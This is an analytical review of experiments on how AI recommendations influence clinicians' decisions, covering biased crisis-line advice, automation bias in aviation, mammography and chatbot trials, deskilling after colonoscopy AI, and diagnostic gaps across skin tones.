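The table compares African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men of no stated religion. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

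| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
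| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Only four of the twenty ratios are statistically significant, and all four are for participants who received biased recommendations. Clinical training did not visibly protect participants against the bias. The effects remained when the researchers adjusted for participants' own race, gender and attitudes toward policing. An experiment on resume screening produced a similar result outside medicine.

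The clinicians' intervals only just exclude 1, so a direct comparison with the clinicians who had no AI is useful. The odds ratio was 1.83 times as high with biased recommendations as without advice for African-American men, and 1.75 times as high for Muslim men. Judging by the published intervals, both differences are significant (p is about 0.02 and 0.04). The non-experts' change was clear for Muslim men but not for African-American men (p is about 0.13). The clinicians' results are probably more reliable, because the researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from the non-experts and only 15 from the clinicians.

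It is less certain that the participants were unbiased to begin with. The summaries stated race and religion outright. One said that the man "has not consumed any drugs or alcohol as he is a practicing Muslim". Participants who read that may have guessed what the study was about, or may have been more careful. Adam and colleagues concede that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that the text did not. The experiment shows that biased advice can create a disparity among people who were showing none, but it can't show how the same advice would affect a dispatcher who is already quicker to send police to a Black man.

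Participants might also have resisted the advice better if they had known about its flaws. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce how much bias people pick up from AI. One of its experiments told some people the system's percentage of errors, others its percentage of correct recommendations, and a control group neither figure.

### More biased than people alone, but not necessarily than the model

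In this experiment, biased recommendations made people's decisions more biased than those of people working alone. But the odds ratios suggest that human review was no worse than letting the model decide.

To see why, suppose that the biased model recommended the police for 80% of African-American men and 40% of white men. Suppose also that clinicians called the police in 50% of cases when the model recommended it and in 26% when it did not. Those two rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.8, which is what Adam and colleagues measured for the effect of a biased police recommendation on clinicians. The clinicians would then call the police for:

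- 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 26% = 45.2% of African-American men
- 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 26% = 35.6% of white men

The gap is 9.6 percentage points, and the odds ratio is about 1.5, close to the real result. The model's own gap is 40 points, so review removes about three quarters of the model's disparity in this example. The clinicians did not have the remaining disparity before.

The model's rates are invented, so the exact size of the reduction means little. Its direction is more dependable because, as with error rates, reviewers cannot widen the model's gap if they respond to its advice the same way for both groups and are otherwise even-handed.

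A hotline whose staff now decide without AI would therefore have good reason to refuse this model, but one that plans to automate anyway would probably do better to keep human reviewers.

### Chest pain, with the same advice for both patients

A later randomized study found no increase in disparity when physicians used a language model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors used the same script. The physicians did not know that the researchers were interested in demographic bias.

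Each physician answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each of the first two, the physician saw a response that GPT-4 had generated in advance. After each of the last two, the physician could ask GPT-4 questions directly. Each time, the physician could then change the answer.

| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
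| After GPT-4 | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Accuracy rose by 18 points in both groups, with no significant difference between the two improvements (p = 0.88). Much of the gain came from the triage question. Only 12% of physicians initially gave the right answer, which was full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Initially, 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week.

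This does not contradict the crisis-line experiment, because GPT-4's advice was not biased. Goh and colleagues queried it repeatedly, with and without demographic details, and its suggested answers did not vary with the patient's race or gender. The closest equivalent in the crisis-line experiment is the group given unbiased recommendations, which also showed no significant disparity. If physicians follow good advice equally often for both patients, it can improve everyone's care without closing an existing gap.

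Physicians did significantly better for the Black woman, which is odd because an earlier study with the same videos had found the usual bias. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that bias in medical decisions is inconsistent. In either case, the Black patient in this study had no disadvantage that GPT-4 could have worsened or corrected.

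With one case and 25 physicians per group, the study could also have missed a moderate change in the gap. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try. The physicians also had to read the heart tracing themselves, and many may have missed its abnormality, while GPT-4 received a written description of it. The researchers think this mattered little because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

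The physicians may have kept their judgment partly because they had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. The crisis-line participants, by contrast, saw the advice along with the call.

### Recommendations and flags

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed people to keep their original, unbiased decision-making. The disparity figures alone only weakly support this. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the interval for African-American men runs up to 1.65, so it includes the 1.54 found with biased recommendations. When the two groups of clinicians are compared directly, the difference is significant for Muslim men (p ≈ 0.03) but not for African-American men (p ≈ 0.25). The non-experts' results have the same pattern, with p-values of about 0.003 for Muslim men and 0.07 for African-American men.

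Better evidence comes from how closely people followed the model. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling them by 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag multiplied those odds by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33), which is indistinguishable from no effect. These intervals don't overlap. The difference was larger for non-experts, whose odds were multiplied by 3.82 with a recommendation and 0.99 with a flag.

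Adam told MIT EECS that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. There are at least two other possible reasons. The biased model recommended the police more often overall than the unbiased one, so clinicians may have ignored its flags because there were too many of them. They did respond to the unbiased model's flags, with an odds ratio of 1.57. If so, a biased model that flagged a normal number of calls might have influenced their decisions. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians did not ignore the same excess of police recommendations when they were given as instructions. The difference may also lie in the calls without a flag. Participants can follow a recommendation to send medical help, but they can easily overlook the absence of a flag.

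McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer an economic theory of why a recommendation might influence decisions even when it contains no new information. They treat it as a default that people see a downside to departing from. A doctor who ignores a recommended procedure, for example, may fear the consequences if the patient gets worse. In their model, this makes people respond too strongly to advice, and withholding a recommendation can sometimes improve decisions. Field evidence for such an effect comes from Kentucky, where judges already knew defendants' risk levels when the state began recommending release without money bail for lower-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

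A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. They measured each person's evidence threshold with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes the person accepts, F is the share of false themes the person accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person says yes on weaker evidence. Compared with having no AI, a plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For people who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, c fell by only 0.09, which was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups,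 and people with more knowledge of the task were no less affected.

A crisis line with a lower threshold would send the police to more men who didn't need them, possibly with no change in overall accuracy. But these were word puzzles, and the difference between 0.19 and 0.09 is small when each figure has a standard error of 0.06. The result for recommendations with explanations is more convincing.

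Removing the recommendation has a drawback, because people can ignore good information as easily as bad. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 cancer specialists a hypothetical algorithm's survival predictions for three patients with advanced lung cancer. The share of accurate prognoses rose by 20.9 points from a baseline of 54.9%, but the rates at which they recommended palliative care or a discussion of future care changed by only about one point. The non-experts on the crisis line seem to have ignored good information too, since they did not significantly follow the flags even when the model was unbiased.

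It is also hard to separate describing an action from recommending it. In Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 physicians talked through sepsis cases while using various AI displays. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, though not always as the recommended treatment. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those 12 did so. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered it. The numbers are small, but merely mentioning an action seems to lead people to consider it.

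A less directive format can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's diagnosis to physicians. When the diagnosis was wrong, physicians followed it in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases if it came as a standard answer, but in 63.3% to 80.0% if it came at the top of a list of possible diagnoses. Perhaps they took the list as a sign that the model had already weighed the alternatives.

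Adding more explanatory information to a prediction does not help either. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people who received the most explanatory information agreed with a discriminatory model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. The two groups that received the most information were also the most likely to call the model fair.

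A hospital therefore can't assume that a flag is safe just because it doesn't include a recommendation. It would have to test the exact display with its own staff, using both correct and incorrect outputs.

### Violence flags in emergency departments

Staff in some emergency departments already decide, without AI, which patients' records get a violence flag. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,121 mental health visits to a children's emergency department. A social worker there fills in a short form about the patient's behavior, then rates the risk of aggression as low, moderate or high. The form has no scoring rule.

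Among visits with a completed form, staff flagged the patient as high-risk in 19.8% of visits by Black patients, 9.8% of visits by white patients and 4.7% of visits by Hispanic patients. The odds ratio for Black compared with white patients was 1.71 after adjustment for age, sex and insurance. Among patients whose forms recorded a history of violence but no other aggressive behavior, staff flagged 72 of 222 Black patients and 3 of 28 white patients, an odds ratio of 4.00. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.16 to 13.69, because so few white patients had a flag. Social workers may also have known things that the form did not record. In *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*, Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023) found behavioral flags on the records of 4.0 per 1,000 Black adult patients and 2.4 per 1,000 white adult patients.

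These flags affect staff. In *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags*, more than half of the nurses interviewed said that a flag made them approach the patient with caution. Some admitted to treating flagged patients differently in ways they saw as negative, though the nurses insisted that the quality of care did not suffer. Most also considered the flags unhelpful, so nurses can act on a flag even when they don't find it useful.

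The crisis-line experiment measured one decision per flag. At the children's hospital, a high-risk flag reappears at every later emergency visit within the health system, even if staff have since judged the child to be at low risk. A small effect at each visit could add up for a child who comes back often.

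## Why doctors accept wrong advice: mammography and chatbot trials

Many clinicians in the *JAMA* and crisis-line experiments followed wrong advice even though they had the facts of each case. Most studies of why people do this do not cover patients' race or sex, so they bear on discrimination only indirectly. They are relevant here because they measure how often reviewers catch errors, and a reviewer who misses errors in general will probably also miss those that mainly affect one group.

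### Flight simulators in the 1990s

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a similar experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

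Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or map.

Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If the 88 events had been patients from a majority group and the 12 had been patients from a minority, the aid would have raised accuracy for the majority from 82% to 94% and cut it for the minority from 99% to 47%.

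A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or telling students that they must check the aid against the gauges. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand reduced only one of them. Students who got this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Similar training may therefore not help patients whom a system wrongly fails to flag.

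### Mammograms with the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on next steps such as a biopsy or another scan. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

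| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Estimated errors over the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the formula for errors after review, assuming that the rates for right advice held throughout the 40 cases. The supposed AI was wrong in 30% of those cases. By this calculation, inexperienced readers made more errors than the AI would have made alone, and very experienced readers made only slightly fewer. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch was surprised that the advice affected them too.

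A smaller gap in error rates between two groups of patients can mean that reviewers have added mistakes for everyone. The inexperienced readers had a catch rate of 19.8% and a wrongful override rate of 20.3%. If each rate had been the same for both groups, review would have reduced a gap in the AI's error rates by about 40%, even though it raised the average number of errors.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these readings with readings done without AI. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice gives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It is unclear whether these conditions exaggerated or understated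 the effect of wrong advice, because frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, but readers who know that nobody will be hurt may check less carefully.

In a later study, experience protected doctors much better against wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. In the cancer cases, the less experienced group's accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrong.

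The size of the errors may explain the difference. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a resident who knew the subject could easily tell that something was wrong. If a biased model shifted every estimate for one group by five points, even a senior doctor would be unlikely to notice.

### Chatbots with planted errors

Hospitals often respond to such findings by proposing training in the use of AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, most of them at universities and hospitals in Lahore, tested 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in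 three of the six recommendations.

*NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% when the recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when half of them contained errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6). The harm in cases with flawed recommendations was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the averages also include cases with correct ones. If all the harm occurred in the flawed cases, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

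The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI.

The same team then tried changing the display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two nudges, which are small changes in presentation meant to influence a choice without restricting it. One nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the other was a traffic light for each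 case.

According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's color depends on the recommendation's average confidence rating from three language models made by different companies. The light turns red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians who received the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, although the true effect could be small. The published summary also combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so the nudges may have helped physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice, or both.

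It is less clear that a traffic light would help against discrimination, because the warning comes from other language models. If all three shared a bias against women, they could assign a biased recommendation enough confidence for the physician to see orange or green. The triage audits suggest that only some models would share such a bias.

Both of these trials used written cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to ordinary practice by having 13 family doctors in Spain speak with simulated patients. In some of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations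 with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. (One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.)

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong first diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19). Even if it is real, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions did not come from deference, since doctors would have made many of the same mistakes without seeing the suggestion. The cases may have been misleading for people and software alike. An experiment without such a comparison can easily overstate how much doctors defer.

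### What makes wrong advice persuasive

Accepting a recommendation takes less work than checking it. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation especially when they are busy or short of time, and that clinicians may have to check less carefully to get the time savings expected from AI. Production targets can add to the pressure, as they do for doctors who review insurance claims. The experimental evidence for saved effort is weaker than one might expect. Skitka's students found the task just as difficult with the aid as without it, reported the same effort, and were no better at tracking the target. The family doctors' consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

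The effort of checking advice may matter more than the total amount of work. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI helps doctors find polyps and tumors but has done less for open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, discrimination is about the worst case for a reviewer, because checking for it requires the records of hundreds of patients.

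There is better evidence that AI changes where people look. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening program. The readers judged 60 examinations alone, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also came to rest slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the drop in detection, so readers may also have looked straight at some tumors and taken the absence of an AI mark as reassurance.

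The AI's false alarms did not reduce readers' accuracy in the same way. On 14 normal examinations that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example in which the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers always did the AI reading second, so practice could explain some of this improvement, but it would not easily explain why they missed more cancers.

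The influence on attention is useful when the marks are right. RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas and detect breast cancer more accurately.

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer or number one sees. In a simulation summarized by Human-AI Coevolution, an online index of research, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms under three conditions. When the AI's advice was deliberately wrong and came without an explanation, the researchers identified anchoring in 33.9% of cases and automation bias in 36.1%. Adding heatmaps cut both to about 17%, a much larger benefit than the *JAMA* study found. This difference deserves little weight because the simulation included only six radiologists at one center.

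Trust could also build up from early correct answers. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Someone who initially treated every possible accuracy as equally likely would then estimate that the system was right 92% of the time (11 in 12), so following it was reasonable on that evidence. But Dratsch and colleagues had no group that saw errors from the start, so the experiment can't show how much those ten cases contributed.

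Trust can also fall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, with advice from a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants' trust declined during the study, even though nobody told them which diagnoses were correct. But distrust does not always protect people. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when they were right 94% of the time, and still followed most of the wrong ones.

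Language models may add to the problem because their fluent, confident prose could make a wrong answer sound right. NEJM Clinician calls this the "fluency trap". The idea is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that had tested it directly. Doctors can also be misled without fluent prose. Dratsch's radiologists got only a category and a heatmap and still made many more errors. Sánchez also cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how doctors ordinarily treat a colleague's opinion.

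Finally, people may feel that the machine has taken over part of their responsibility. Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. A hospital therefore can't count on legal liability alone to produce careful review.

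The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. Doctors may likewise sincerely believe they checked a recommendation against the scan when they did not, which is a problem for any hospital that relies on reviewers to certify their own checks.

### Losing skill after using AI

A reviewer can correct a machine only if they can do the task without it. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, doctors could catch fewer of its errors over time even if they do not trust it more. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics began using an AI tool that marks polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The tool was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors worked without it.

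The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

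Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points while it was in use. The apparent loss on days without AI was about three quarters the size of that gain.

The clinics did not randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" periods, so something else may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

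Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have remained just as capable but paid less attention on days when the tool was off. Inattention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, though a patient examined on such a day would be affected either way. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study of AI in colonoscopy, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

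A hospital that discovers its model is biased may want to switch it off and return to its doctors' unaided judgment. If skill loss is real, that judgment may now be worse than when the hospital last measured it.

### When deferring is reasonable

A doctor who never deferred to a machine would also do harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so on these cases the physicians would have done better to copy its answers.

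A simple example shows why. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis that a model gets right 90% of the time and a doctor gets right 75% of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

- The model is right and the doctor is wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases.
- The doctor is right and the model is wrong in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% of cases.

The doctor and the model disagree in 30% of cases, and the model is right in three quarters of those disagreements. A doctor who knows how accurate each of them is, and has no other evidence favoring either answer, should defer to the model.

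The calculation is also a little more robust than it looks. Errors are seldom independent in practice, as the Spanish consultations suggest. But the share of cases in which only the model is right, minus the share in which only the doctor is right, always equals the difference between their accuracy rates, here 15 percentage points. Whichever is more accurate overall will therefore be right more often when they disagree, even if they share many errors. Shared errors reduce the number of disagreements, and a doctor gets no warning when both are wrong.

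Now suppose that the model is right only 60% of the time for one group of patients, while the doctor is still right 75% of the time. For this group, only the model is right in 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.75 × 0.40 = 30%. The doctor is therefore right in two out of three disagreements, so deferring to the model is now a mistake.

If this group makes up a tenth of 1,000 patients, the totals are as follows.

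| Who decides | Errors among 900 other patients | Errors among 100 patients in the group | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor alone | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| The doctor, always deferring to the model | 90 | 40 | 130 |

Deferring nearly halves the total number of errors, but the group's patients suffer 15 more errors than before. The doctor alone made errors equally often in both groups, so deference created the gap of 30 percentage points between their error rates. This can happen even if no one is prejudiced, lazy or overawed by technology.

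A doctor could defer to the model for the majority and not for the group on which it performs badly, but would first have to know about the poor performance, which usually takes an audit. The doctor would also have to know which patients belong to the group, which is harder when the group is defined by something less visible than sex or age, such as speaking through an interpreter.

A doctor can sometimes have good reason to override a model that is more accurate on average. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, but a physical sign it has no access to makes the doctor justifiably 95% sure of a diagnosis. The odds of being right are 19 to 1 for the doctor and 9 to 1 for the model. If the two disagree and their evidence is independent, the doctor is right 19 times in 28, or 68% of the time. But doctors may also feel 95% sure when they have no such evidence.

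In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that if AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those systems. They see a serious drawback in this, since a doctor who cannot understand the system's reasons cannot share them with the patient. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens emphasize in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020) that this opacity also makes it hard to judge how reliable a particular diagnosis is. The doctor in the example above has this problem, because the model's 90% is a fact about most patients and the doctor needs to know whether it applies to this one.

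Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a practical compromise in a 2022 paper, *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. If the AI confirms the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor proceeds. If it disagrees, another human gives a second opinion, so nobody needs to know beforehand which patients the model fails. In the example, suppose a second doctor settles each disagreement and is also right 75% of the time, independently of the first doctor and the model. There would still be 90 errors in the majority, the same as with complete deference, and about 21 in the group, fewer than with the first doctor alone.

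This approach requires a second opinion for 315 of the 1,000 patients. The second doctor would also have to be as accurate on disputed cases as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic because disputed cases are often hard. The two doctors would have to avoid influencing each other or relying on the same machine. In Skitka's simulator, two people watching the same aid missed as much as one person working alone.

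## Skin disease diagnosis, where doctors and models share weaknesses

Reviewers who share a model's weaknesses can miss its mistakes even if they never defer to it. Skin disease diagnosis is a good test of this because many conditions look different on dark skin, and both doctors and models have learned mostly from pictures of light skin.

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The physicians saw photographs without any medical history, much like the pictures patients send their doctors in messages. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight, including eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that appears in the skin. For each image, the physician typed up to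 three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. If a model's answer differed, the experiment then showed it as a suggestion, which the physician could ignore, add to the list or make the leading diagnosis.

The accuracy figures come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images. Before any help, the dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of images and the primary-care physicians for 19%. Both groups were about four points less accurate on dark skin. That is a bigger proportional loss for the primary-care physicians, who missed 22% of the diagnoses they would have made on light skin, compared with 10% for the dermatologists. (The dermatologists' gap was not statistically significant when any of their three diagnoses counted, but it was for their leading diagnosis.)

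The gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 18 to 20 percentage points less often on dark skin for eczema, Lyme disease and pityriasis rosea, a common rash that is not life-threatening. For the lymphoma, the gap was 10 points, and dermatologists were also less likely to order a biopsy when the skin was dark.

### A fair model and a wider gap

The model was a neural network that correctly identified the eight main diseases in 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. To imitate a better future system, the researchers made a second version by changing many of the model's wrong answers to right ones. The second version scored 82% on dark skin and 84% on light skin. Each physician saw suggestions from only one version.

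The table shows how the ordinary version affected accuracy on the eight main diseases.

| Physicians | Leading diagnosis correct, before and after | Right disease anywhere on the list, before and after | Gap between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27%, then 36% | 37%, then 60% | No significant widening |
| Primary-care physicians | 13%, then 22% | 17%, then 47% | 5 points wider |

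Patients with dark skin still benefited. The accuracy of primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses rose by nine points on average, and about a third of the images showed dark skin, which implies gains of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. But the combination amplified the disparity, because the accuracy gap was wider than when these physicians worked alone and wider than the model's own gap, which was very small.

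Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted physicians to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists knew too little about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin. The classic sign of Lyme disease, for example, is a red or pink bull's-eye rash, but on darker skin it may look brown, black, purple or off-white. A generalist who knows only the red version might reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease, or accept a wrong one because they see nothing in the picture that rules it out.

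A model that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still produce a gap in this way. Suppose a generalist has misdiagnosed 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and a model suggests the right disease for half of each group. If the generalist recognizes 40% of the right suggestions on light skin and 20% on dark, the model's suggestions lead to 20 corrected diagnoses in the first group and 10 in the second. A hospital that audited only the model would find it fair. In the earlier examples, the reviewer's catch rates were also unequal, but the model had a gap of its own.

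The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The model tended to be right about classic presentations of a disease. If generalists could already diagnose those presentations in dark skin, the model's suggestions would have added little for dark skin, regardless of how well generalists could rule diseases out. It is also uncertain whether expertise protected the dermatologists. The model's effect on the gap differed significantly between the two professions for the full list of diagnoses (P = 0.034) but not for the leading diagnosis (P = 0.227).

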